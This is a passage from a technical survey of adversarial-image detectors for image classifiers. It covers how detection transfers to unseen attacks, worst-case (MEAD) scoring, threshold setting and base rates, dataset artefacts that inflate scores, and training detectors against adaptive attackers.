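A high score on every attack in the mixture also doesn't show that the detector can catch unseen attacks. Ben Hmida and Khan avoid calling their mixed detector "attack-agnostic" because it was trained on examples of every attack they test it on. To learn whether a mixture helps with new attacks, the experimenter has to leave at least one attack family out of it.

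*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports encouraging results for a detector trained on FGSM-type and PGD images and tested on C&W and three other attacks. The detector caught 98% to 100% of the adversarial images, with accuracies of 93.5% to 97.5%. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, those figures imply false positive rates of 5% to 11%, so the detector achieved part of its high detection rate by flagging many clean images. A rival method that compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the image was slightly more accurate on one of the four attacks and clearly less accurate on the other three.

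Dong and colleagues likewise trained their detector on PGD, C&W and DeepFool together, and reported high accuracy on AutoAttack, on MI-FGSM (a form of BIM with momentum) and on an attack that changes a single pixel. The first two are closely related to PGD. The one-pixel result is more surprising, because none of the three training attacks confines its change to one pixel.

### Studies that report good transfer

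*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2017) was among the first papers to report success on an unseen attack. Its detector computes simple statistics of the classifier's feature maps, such as the largest and smallest values, and passes them through a chain of classifiers. Li and Li trained it on images from the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues. When the protected classifier was AlexNet, the detector was right 83.4% of the time on that attack and 97.3% of the time on a second kind of image that it had not been trained on.

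The second kind was much easier to detect. A genetic algorithm had evolved those images to make the classifier confident, and people can't recognise anything in them. Li and Li attribute the high score to how unnatural the images look, which puts their statistics far from those of any photograph. The result shows that the detector responds to unnatural images in general, which is useful, but it is little evidence that the detector would catch small perturbations from a new algorithm.

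#### A detector that reads layers like a sentence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, turn the feature maps of five layers into a list of vectors and treat the list as a sentence. A small network designed for text then classifies it as clean or adversarial. They trained the detector on each of 11 attack settings in turn and tested it on all 11, with two protected classifiers and three datasets. Their table of results for each pair of training and test attacks is one of the fullest available, and it includes both minimum-distortion attacks and attacks that cap the perturbation size.

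The reported average AUC on unseen attacks is above 98% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only with the better training attacks. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on DeepFool averaged 99.3% over the other ten settings, and its lowest result was 96.1%, on PGD with a cap of 0.02. On the same PGD images, a detector trained on FGSM with a cap of 0.1 had an AUC of 79.3%, and one trained on JSMA had 69.8%.

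Results varied much more on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Wang and colleagues mention that the AUC fell below 50% on AutoAttack when they trained the detector on EAD, an attack related to C&W. Their tables contain 11 results below 50%, all on AutoAttack, from detectors trained on several attacks. The lowest is 26.7%, which means the detector usually ranked adversarial images below clean ones.

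With a ResNet-34 and AutoAttack perturbations capped at 8/255, the AUC of the detector trained on DeepFool fell from 99.9% on CIFAR-10 to 34.8% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the detector still had an AUC of 91.7% on PGD with the same cap, even though AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD.

One possible explanation is that the two attacks were not equally strong. Wang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 0.002, so it could move a value at most 0.02 from its starting point, even if the cap allowed more. AutoAttack probably pushed images further past the decision boundary. A detector trained on DeepFool may have learnt to flag images close to a boundary, and would then classify AutoAttack's images as clean. The CIFAR-100 classifier classified only 75% of clean images correctly, so many clean images were probably close to a boundary too. This explanation doesn't cover the detectors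 trained on FGSM, which also failed on AutoAttack when Inception-V3 was the protected classifier.

Wang and colleagues recommend combining detectors trained on DeepFool and on PGD. That would have covered the gap for ResNet-34, where the PGD detectors scored nearly 100% on AutoAttack. But if the system flags an image whenever either detector does, two detectors that each flag 2% of clean images can together flag up to 4%.

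#### A detector built on a pre-trained encoder

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, adapted CLIP to detect adversarial images of faces. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only a small added network and the prompt vectors for "clean" and "adversarial". Their results cover eight attacks, with perturbations capped at 5/255. The detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.8% accuracy on five unseen attacks, including BIM and PGD.

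On TIPIM, an attack that hides a person's identity from face recognition, the detector's accuracy was 94.5% but its macro-F1 was only 84.4%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for clean and adversarial images, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The published scores are consistent with a test set in which about 7% of the images were clean. The detector made almost no mistakes in the FGSM test, so it can have had only a few false positives, and nearly all its errors on TIPIM must be misses. It missed only about 6% of the TIPIM images, but these misses lower macro-F1 sharply because they are almost as numerous as the clean images. Macro-F1 therefore understates how well the detector transferred to TIPIM.

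The perturbation cap explains most of the remaining shortfall. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the cap to 10/255, macro-F1 rose to 98.8% on TIPIM but stayed at about 94% on TI-FGSM. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient before taking its sign, so its unfamiliar pattern probably mattered more than the size of the perturbation.

All eight attacks follow the classifier's gradient, in either a series of small steps or one large one. The matrix doesn't include DeepFool, C&W, JSMA or any attack that works without gradients. The results are strong evidence that detection transfers between attacks within one family, at perturbation caps of 5 and 10 grey levels on large images, but they don't support the word "universal" in the paper's title.

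### The same two attacks in three studies

Zhang and colleagues got much better results on FGSM and JSMA than Gong and colleagues because the attacks they trained on resembled the ones they tested on. This resemblance can't explain all the differences between studies, because three of them tested nearly the same pair of attacks and got very different results. The table gives their scores for iterated L∞ attacks (BIM or PGD) and L2 DeepFool. For Wang and colleagues, it uses PGD with a perturbation cap of 0.02 and a ResNet-34.

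| Study | Detector's input | Trained on BIM or PGD, tested on DeepFool | Trained on DeepFool, tested on BIM or PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues, ImageNet | One fairly deep layer | 66% accuracy | 81% accuracy |
| Dong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Estimated perturbation | 51–55% accuracy | 50% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Five layers | 93% AUC | 96% AUC |

Part of the difference may come from comparing accuracy with AUC. A badly placed threshold lowers accuracy but not AUC, so Dong and colleagues' detectors might have had an AUC well above 50% on the attacks they missed.

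The detector's input probably matters as well. Attacks that leave different patterns in the pixels can still have a common effect on the classifier, because they all have to move the image towards another class. A detector that reads several of the classifier's layers may be able to learn this effect. Wang and colleagues found that adding more layers steadily improved detection of DeepFool, at least in matched tests. But their failures on CIFAR-100 came from the same design, so reading several layers does not guarantee success.

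Attack strength is harder to compare. Wang and colleagues capped PGD perturbations at about 5 grey levels, and Metzen and colleagues capped BIM perturbations at 2, while Dong and colleagues don't state their cap. The strength of an attack also depends on its settings. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on FGSM with a cap of 0.1 had an AUC of 100% on C&W but 81% on EAD. They had set C&W to continue until the wrong label led by a margin, and they describe its perturbations as relatively large. A report that a detector transfers to C&W is therefore hard to interpret without the average perturbation size.

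### Scoring by the worst attack

Even a good matrix has to be summarised, and an average gives the same score to a detector that catches 75% of the images from each of four attacks and one that catches every image from three attacks and none from the fourth. The main purpose of MEAD, by Granese and colleagues, is to propose a stricter score.

MEAD applies a set of attacks to each clean test photograph and discards the results that don't fool the protected classifier. The photograph counts as detected only if the detector flags every remaining version. MEAD doesn't change the false positive rate. In effect, each photograph receives the detector's lowest score among the successful attacks on it, so one can still vary the threshold and compute an AUC.

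The table works through an invented example with five photographs and three attacks.

| Photograph | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | MEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| 2 | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| 3 | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| 4 | caught | caught | did not fool the classifier | caught |
| 5 | missed | caught | caught | missed |

The detector catches 11 of the 14 successful attacks, or 79%, but its MEAD score is only 2 out of 5 photographs, or 40%. If all three misses had been on photograph 5, the average would still be 79%, but the MEAD score would be 80%. The MEAD score therefore also depends on whether the missed attacks are on the same photograph or on different ones.

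More generally, suppose that k attacks all fool the classifier on every photograph and the detector catches a share p of the images from each attack. The MEAD score then lies between 1 − k(1 − p) and p. If the detector catches each of four attacks 90% of the time, the score is between 60% and 90%, and it would be about 66% if the misses were independent.

Granese and colleagues applied MEAD to three detectors trained on PGD images with an L∞ cap of 0.03125, or about 8 grey levels. They ran the attacks with up to four losses and grouped them by norm and cap, so each MEAD score covers attacks of the same nominal size. One detector, KD-BU, uses the density of the classifier's last-layer features and the classifier's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, its average AUC against L1 attacks was 70% to 74% when each loss was tested separately, but 51% when it had to catch the attacks from every loss. LID, another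 of the detectors, was tested at a threshold that catches 95% of L1 attacks. It flagged 50% of clean images when the attacks used Gini impurity, 82% to 84% for the other three losses, and 95% under MEAD.

Averaged over the norms, the three detectors trained on PGD had MEAD AUCs of 53%, 64% and 72% on CIFAR-10. Two detectors trained only on clean images scored 65% and 66%. Training on PGD gave no consistent advantage once the test included other attacks. The best of the three, which uses statistics typical of natural photographs, did better on L∞ attacks than on L1 or L2 attacks, as expected from its training.

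MEAD scores depend heavily on the set of attacks. Each added attack gives the detector another chance to miss, so a longer list usually lowers the score even if the detector hasn't changed. In Granese and colleagues' tests, L∞ attacks seemed hardest to detect, which they attribute to the L∞ groups containing the most algorithms. A MEAD score can also be higher than a single-attack score, because a photograph on which one attack fails is excluded from that attack's test but still counts in MEAD if another attack succeeds. MEAD scores give a fair comparison of two detectors only if both were tested on the same attacks.

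The choice between an average and a worst-case score also depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker picks one algorithm and submits one image, the relevant score is the detection rate for that algorithm, which is a single cell of the matrix. An attacker who can submit many versions of the same photograph needs only one to get through, so MEAD gives a closer estimate of how often that attacker would succeed.

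## Setting the threshold and finding false signals in the data

Lowering a detector's threshold raises its detection rate on every attack, so detection rates mean little until the builder has fixed the threshold. Builders usually decide how many false alarms are acceptable, then choose the threshold that produces that number.

### Setting the threshold on clean images

The builder runs the detector on clean images that were not used in training, then sets the threshold so that the share of images scoring above it equals the target false positive rate. With 10,000 images and a target of 1%, 100 images score above the threshold. This requires no adversarial images.

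*Feature Squeezing* (2017) set its thresholds this way. Its detector compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, such as ones with fewer colour levels. The target was a false positive rate of at most 5%, but the rates measured on other clean images were 3.98% for MNIST, 4.93% for CIFAR-10 and 8.33% for ImageNet. The ImageNet threshold came from only about 450 clean images, and the test used about as many, so chance could move the result by two or three points. The paper also reports the combination of simplifications that detected attacks best, and this choice favours combinations whose threshold happened to come out low.

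A safety margin protects against such sampling errors. Suppose the target rate is α and the builder accepts a probability δ of exceeding it. The most cautious choice is to use the highest of n clean scores as the threshold. This fails only if all n scores fall below the level that a share α of clean images exceeds, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The builder therefore needs

$$n \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

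clean images, a minimum given in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). For δ = 5%, that is 299 images for a target of 1% and 2,995 for a target of 0.1%.

With more images, the threshold can be less strict. Wan and Yang used 50,000 images for a target false positive rate of 0.1%. Without a margin, 50 of those images would score above the threshold, but with δ = 5% the rule allows only 38. Their detector's measured false positive rate ranged from 0.007% to 0.036% across different sets of 3,000 images, and from 0.024% to 0.031% across sets of 20,000.

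The guarantee holds only if the system later receives the same kind of images. Wan and Yang set thresholds on ImageNet for a target false positive rate of 0.5%, then ran the detectors on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. One rival detector, based on LID, flagged 57% of the clean satellite images. Resetting its threshold with 3,000 EuroSAT images cut this to 0.2%, but its detection rate fell from 84% to 29%. A new threshold can restore the false positive rate, but the detector will still miss adversarial images whose scores overlap with those of clean ones.

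### Why accuracy on a half-and-half test misleads

When half the test images are adversarial, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean images that pass, so very different detectors can have the same accuracy. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or entirely useless. It might catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch every attack but flag 80% of clean images. They ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

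Choosing the threshold that gives the highest accuracy has the same weakness, because it treats false alarms and missed attacks as equally common and serious. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a threshold chosen this way on a balanced set of 12,000 images. *Feature Squeezing* rejects the practice because most real inputs are harmless, so a detector with high accuracy could still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

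*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reported the AUC instead of accuracy, because accuracy depends on the threshold. But a high AUC can hide weak detection at low false positive rates. On MNIST, the *Feature Squeezing* detector had an AUC of 99.4% and caught 98% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 3.98%, but 79% at a rate of 0.40%. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) excluded defences that reported only an AUC, because it could not derive a useful bound on their errors from the AUC alone.

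### How many alarms are right

In use, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common adversarial images are. If a share π of all inputs is adversarial, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{adversarial} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs is adversarial, so a million images include 1,000 attacks. The first row of the table uses the rates from Carlini and Wagner's re-test of Metzen and colleagues' detector, and the last row uses those of Wan and Yang's detector on 40-step PGD. The two middle rows use hypothetical rates.

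| True positive rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 28% | 810 | 279,720 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 99.97% | 0.027% | about 1,000 | about 270 | 79% |

If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a detector that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of image would still raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Reducing false positives improves this ratio much more than catching more attacks does. At a false positive rate of 1%, raising the true positive rate from 80% to 100% increases the share of correct alarms only from 7% to 9%.

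Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In his example, 20 of a million daily log records belong to intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. He cites studies of industrial control rooms which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

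Base rates also matter when comparing published results. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tested eight detectors on the same attacks but at different false positive rates. On MNIST, NIC, which looks for unusual activity in the classifier's layers, caught nearly 100% of attacks on average, and MagNet caught 79%. But NIC flagged 10.1% of clean digits, while MagNet flagged 0.2%. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were an attack, about 1% of the images NIC flagged would be attacks, compared with 28% for MagNet.

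The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an illustration. Nobody knows the real rate for most systems, and an attacker can change it by sending more images. The number of false alarms is easier to predict, because it depends almost entirely on the false positive rate and the number of images. With a false positive rate of 1%, a camera that supplies 30 images a second would set off about 18 false alarms a minute.

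### False signals

A detector can also do well because the clean and adversarial images in the dataset differ in some way that has little to do with the attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem with a malware classifier trained on harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. It caught 96% of the malware, but 85% when all the apps came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app in the mixed data, so the classifier had partly learnt where apps came from. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so the drop in detection would have been easy to overlook.

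#### The border of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from most to least variation across the training images. Adversarial digits had unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to how the dataset was made. Its makers centred each digit on a larger blank grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns describe mostly these pixels and account for almost none of the variation among clean digits. A typical attack changes the border pixels slightly, which is enough for the detector to catch it.

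Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, which has no blank border. Changes to MNIST's border do reveal an attacker who doesn't avoid making them, but the border is specific to that dataset, so this result doesn't carry over to photographs. The same artefact may have helped other detectors on MNIST, though it can't explain Gong and colleagues' high scores on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

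To check whether the network relies on border pixels, the builder can set the border to zero in both the clean and the adversarial images and repeat the test, or use another dataset. The builder can also compare the network with a simple rule, such as flagging any digit with a non-zero corner pixel. If the rule does as well as the network, the network's score is no evidence that it has learnt anything more.

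#### Pixel values that no file can hold

Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, but attacks compute fractional ones. FGSM with an ε of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale moves each value by 7.65 grey levels, leaving it 0.35 of a level from the nearest whole number unless it is clipped to black or white. A program that only checks for fractions would catch every such image, and a network could learn to do the same. Checking for fractions would be useless against an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files, because saving the image removes them.

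The remedy is to round the pixel values of every adversarial image, save it in a lossless format, and load it again before training or testing. The builder then has to run the protected classifier on the reloaded images, because rounding can undo a weak attack. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding, for this reason. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding made almost no difference to large perturbations, but that images from attacks that stop just past a decision boundary sometimes returned to the correct label.

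An attacker can also choose which way to round each value. *DMS* (2024) uses the classifier's gradient to decide, and Bonnet and colleagues used a procedure that keeps the image adversarial while limiting the distortion. Simple rounding can therefore make the attacks in a test weaker than those a real attacker would send. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) explains that the rounding problem also affects networks that rescale their inputs, because converting an attacked image back to whole grey levels and then rescaling it doesn't recover the same numbers.

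#### Different processing of the two halves

Suppose the clean photographs are JPEG files, while the adversarial copies were resized, attacked and saved again in another format. Resizing smooths fine detail and JPEG compression leaves faint traces, so a detector could tell the two sets apart without using the perturbation.

Clean images should go through exactly the same code as the adversarial images, with the perturbation set to zero. These copies, labelled 0, should replace the original clean images in training and testing. To check an existing dataset, the builder can train a second detector to tell the zero-perturbation copies from the clean images already in it. If this detector is more than 50% accurate on new images, the processing leaves a trace.

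If the system compresses incoming images, the experimenter should compress them too, then recheck which attacks still work. *Feature Squeezing* cites an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which very strong JPEG compression undid up to 30% of successful FGSM attacks whose perturbations were capped at 16 grey levels.

Noisy copies of clean images are another useful control. Aldahdooh and colleagues included such copies, labeled "clean", when they trained two of their detectors, KD-BU and LID, and matched the size of the noise to that of the adversarial perturbation. Adding these copies to the test set shows whether a detector responds to attacks or to any noise of that size. If it flags most of them, it will probably also flag photographs taken in poor light.

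#### The same photograph in training and testing

Splitting the data by original image can fail if the dataset contains duplicates. Wan and Yang compared file hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to keep the same file from being used for two purposes. This comparison finds only exact copies, so the builder should also look for test images whose pixel values are very close to those of a training image.

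Such a leak can lower or raise the detector's score. A detector that has memorised a clean photograph in the training set may also label its adversarial copy in the test set as clean, which lowers the score. But a rule that gives each test image the opposite label to its near-identical version in the training set would be right every time, without having learnt anything about detecting attacks in new pictures.

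Training the detector on test images causes a similar problem. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained one detector, NSS, on all the test images for which the attack succeeded. Its 0% false positive rate on MNIST may therefore be partly the result of testing it on images used in its training. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% relied at least partly on information that would not be available in practice.

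### Successful and failed attacks

An attacked image that the classifier still labels correctly can count as adversarial, or the experimenter can leave it out. The choice matters most for detectors that measure the classifier's reaction. *Feature Squeezing* reports the two groups separately:

| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
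| MNIST | 98.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 25.0% | 8.3% |

A failed attack hardly changes the classifier's output, so this detector usually misses it. Counting failed attacks therefore lowers the detection rate, especially when many attacks fail. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.40% on MNIST, the detector caught 79% of successful attacks but only 69% of all attempts. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every attack succeeded, it caught 62% of successful attacks and 61% of all attempts. Whether to count failed attacks matters less for a detector like Gong and colleagues', which also flagged failed attacks on SVHN.

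Only successful attacks should count when judging how well the detector protects the classifier. Wan and Yang include an image only if the classifier was right before the attack and wrong afterwards, which left 3,066 of their 5,000 photographs for 40-step PGD. Failed attempts also matter for early warning, because flagging one alerts the operator that someone is trying to attack. For this reason, *Feature Squeezing* keeps failed attempts separate from clean images and doesn't count flags on them as false positives.

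An operator may care most about the share of attack attempts that both fool the classifier and escape detection. In Bonnet and colleagues' test, PGD fooled the classifier 88% of the time and SRNet missed 6.7% of those images, so 5.9% of attempts got through. A detector can miss many images from an attack that seldom works and still do well on this measure.

The report should also define success. *Feature Squeezing* counts a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier gives the label the attacker wanted. With one version of JSMA on MNIST, 48% of attempts succeeded and the classifier labelled 40% correctly. It mislabelled the other 12%, but these count as failures because the label was not the one the attacker wanted.

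### A worked report for an invented detector

The detector and all its results here are invented. It screens inputs to a classifier of 224×224 photographs and was trained on PGD images with an L∞ limit of 2 grey levels. All images, clean and adversarial, went through the same resizing, rounding and saving. No photograph appears in more than one set.

The builder used 10,000 clean images to set the threshold for a target false positive rate of 1%, allowing a 5% chance of exceeding that rate. This left 83 of the images above the threshold. The detector then flagged 166 of 20,000 other clean images, including those the classifier got wrong, for a false positive rate of 0.83% with a 95% upper limit of 0.94%. It flagged 1.1% of clean images with added random noise of the same size as the perturbation. A second detector, trained to recognise copies with zero perturbation, scored 50.3%, which is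 about chance.

The builder then attacked 5,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. None of the attacks took the detector into account, and the builder checked every result after rounding. The builder did not use DeepFool in training.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Successful attacks caught | Failed attacks flagged | Fooled it and escaped | Alarms right at 1 attack in 1,000 |
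|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cap 1 | 3,000 | 70% | 25% | 18% | 8% |
| PGD, cap 2 | 4,600 | 96% | 50% | 4% | 10% |
| PGD, cap 8 | 5,000 | 99% | none failed | 1% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 4,800 | 55% | 10% | 43% | 6% |

The last column assumes that every attack in the traffic succeeds and is of the kind in that row. For DeepFool, the report should also give the average L2 size of the perturbations. The worst-case (MEAD) score across all four attacks is 41%.

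The detector is 98% accurate on a balanced test at the perturbation cap it was trained on, but that figure alone is misleading. An attacker who switched to DeepFool would get 43% of images past the detector. Even against the attack it was trained on, about nine in ten alarms would be false when adversarial images are rare.

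## Training the detector against an attack that adapts to it

Most of the tests so far involve attackers who target only the protected classifier. An informed attacker can also target the detector by following its gradients, since it is a neural network too. A detector trained on a fixed set of images is especially vulnerable. It has learnt to recognise the images one attack usually produces, but its training doesn't determine its output on the many other images within the perturbation cap. Some of those will fool the classifier and also get a low score from the detector.

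Gong and colleagues tested their detector against this kind of attacker in 2017. After training it on FGSM images, they ran FGSM again, this time against the detector, on both clean and adversarial test images. The detector still flagged all the adversarial images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and they concluded that it was robust to a second attack. But it also flagged at least 99% of the clean images put through the second attack. They didn't consider this a problem, because the detector's main purpose is to block adversarial images.

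A less encouraging explanation is that FGSM leaves a pattern the detector has learnt to recognise, and running FGSM again adds more of it to any image. In that case, the test shows only that the detector catches whatever FGSM has altered. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors, including this one, and all ten failed against attackers who knew about them.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained 18 detectors on fixed sets of PGD images with perturbations capped at 16 grey levels. They used six network designs on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet. All 18 detectors had an AUC of 100% against new PGD images, but 15 had an AUC that rounds to 0% against an attack on the classifier and detector together. Those 15 gave adversarial images lower scores than clean ones almost every time, so changing the detection threshold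 would not have helped.

### The min-max objective

The remedy is to make new adversarial images throughout training, each time attacking the detector as it currently stands. The cross-entropy loss for an ordinary detector uses whatever adversarial image the chosen attack produced. The new objective uses the worst one the cap allows:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log\big(1-p_\phi(x_i)\big)+\max_{\delta\in S_i}\big(-\log p_\phi(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

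Here φ stands for the detector's weights, and S_i is the set of perturbations δ within the cap ε that make the classifier mislabel image i. The inner maximisation finds the successful attack that the detector scores lowest. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to raise that score while keeping the scores of clean images low. Mądry and colleagues used the same nested structure to train classifiers.

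Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates the solution with an iterated attack such as PGD. For each batch of clean images, the attack runs against both the detector, which is held fixed during this step, and the classifier, which stays fixed throughout training. The detector then gets one update on the clean images and the new adversarial ones. Because this update changes the detector, the attack has to run again for the next batch.

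The training objective has to require that the classifier be wrong, because otherwise δ could be zero and the detector would have to label the same image both clean and adversarial. The two loss terms for each image would then add up to at least −log(1 − p) − log p, which is lowest when p is 0.5, so the detector could do no better than output 0.5 for every image. Lapid and colleagues address this by having the attack raise the classifier's loss as well as the detector's. Other researchers have changed the detector's task to avoid the contradiction.

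### The first experiment, at one grey level

Metzen and colleagues had already trained a detector against a changing attack in 2017. They computed new adversarial images for every batch, altering each image with probability 0.5. Their attack was a form of BIM that gave weight σ to fooling the detector and 1 − σ to fooling the classifier. They drew σ at random between 0 and 1 during training, so the detector also trained on attacks aimed mainly at the classifier.

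This kind of training could cycle instead of converging, with the detector forgetting old attacks as it learns new ones. Metzen and colleagues recognised this risk but found that training converged even without careful tuning.

The test used CIFAR-10 with a cap of 1 grey level and eleven values of σ from 0 to 1. Only images that fooled the classifier counted, since an attack could otherwise evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged. When σ was 0.3 or 0.4, the accuracy of a detector trained on a fixed set fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. The accuracy of the detector trained on changing attacks stayed above 70% for every σ.

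That is a clear improvement, but 70% is still low, and the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

Metzen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the improvement. Fewer images may now fool both networks, or such images may still exist but be harder to find by following gradients. In the second case, a better search could find them.

### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, replaced the single detector with one for each class. If the classifier labels an image "truck", the system passes it to the truck detector, which decides whether it really is a clean picture of a truck. The truck detector's training set consists of clean trucks and perturbed pictures of everything else:

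$$\min_{\theta_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}\big[-\log h_k(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\notin D_k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}-\log\big(1-h_k(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

D_k is the set of clean images of class k, h_k(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that x is one of them, and 𝔼 denotes an average. The training is called asymmetrical because only images from other classes are perturbed. The objective no longer needs the condition that the classifier is wrong, because the detector should reject images from other classes even when δ is zero. For example, the truck detector should reject a clean picture of a cat.

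Yin and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 detector with PGD attacks aimed at it. With a cap of 2 grey levels in both training and testing, the ten AUCs averaged 98.0%, ranging from 95.0% for cats to 99.3% for ships. With a cap of 8, they averaged 89.4%, ranging from 78.9% for cats to 95.5% for cars. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best version of each detector by its performance on the test images.

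A larger cap on the perturbation makes an informed attacker harder to detect, because the attacker can use the larger changes to evade the detector as well as to fool the classifier. The airplane detector trained at 8 grey levels had an AUC of 98.4% against attacks capped at 2, but 92.3% against attacks capped at 8. When the attacker is unaware of the detector, larger perturbations tend to be easier to detect.

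The attack's step size during training also made a large difference. Yin and colleagues trained two airplane detectors at a cap of 2 with ten attack steps each, one with steps of 0.5 grey levels and the other with steps of 1. The table shows their AUCs against two PGD attacks.

| Attack used in the test | Trained with steps of 0.5 | Trained with steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
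| 40 steps of 0.1 | 98.9% | 88.5% |

Someone who ran only the coarser test would have chosen the worse detector. Yin and colleagues think images made with large steps are so noisy that a detector can learn to detect them easily without learning anything useful about finer attacks. Their main detectors at a cap of 8 passed a similar check. Increasing the attack from 40 steps to 500 lowered the airplane detector's AUC only from 92.3% to 92.0%.

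A small change of this kind doesn't rule out a different attack that does much better. Stronger attacks later broke several published detectors, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which reported some of these breaks, re-tested Yin and colleagues' design. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* gives another reason for doubt: Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 claim, converted into a claim about a classifier's robustness, would far exceed the best known result. Their AUCs are therefore best treated as upper limits on how well the detectors would do against the strongest attack.

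### Nearly perfect scores at 16 grey levels

Lapid and colleagues retrained their failed detectors with the min-max objective. Against attacks on both networks, every AUC was then at least 94%, and most were 99% or more. At a false positive rate of 5%, no more than 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 37% to 100% before retraining. Most of the detectors also worked when the attack targeted a classifier they had not been trained with.

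Their own tests at smaller caps give a reason to doubt these scores. The attacks generally succeeded more often as the cap shrank, up to 17% of the time. But an attacker with a cap of 16 grey levels can use any perturbation that a smaller cap allows, so the best attack at 16 must succeed at least as often as the best one at a smaller cap. For the detectors that did worse at smaller caps, the attack at 16 must have missed perturbations that would have worked.

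The step size may be part of the reason. Lapid and colleagues used steps of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale (nearly 8 grey levels), about half their cap. Yin and colleagues' misleading detector also came from steps of half the cap. Lapid and colleagues report that the attacker's loss now levelled off at a high value. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the search was getting stuck.

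Training a detector against informed attackers can also weaken it against simpler ones. On ImageNet, such training lowered one ResNet-18 detector's AUC against plain PGD from 100% to 95%. Including some attacks on the classifier alone in each batch might prevent this. Metzen and colleagues roughly do so by choosing σ at random.

### A verifier trained with activation signatures

*Learning to Verify*, published by Vashagh and Razavi-Far in November 2026, gives a less flattering but more believable picture. Their detector, which they call a verifier, starts as a copy of the protected classifier. It then learns to give the correct label to images that attack both networks. A perturbed cat should still get the label "cat", so clean and perturbed versions never need contradictory labels. The system uses the verifier as a second opinion:

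$$A(x)=1-\pi_\phi\big(\hat{y}(x)\mid x\big)$$

Here ŷ(x) is the classifier's label for image x, and π is the probability the verifier gives to that label. If the classifier labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 3%, the score A is 0.97. The system rejects the image if A is above the threshold for trucks, which is set so that about 5% of clean images labelled "truck" score above it.

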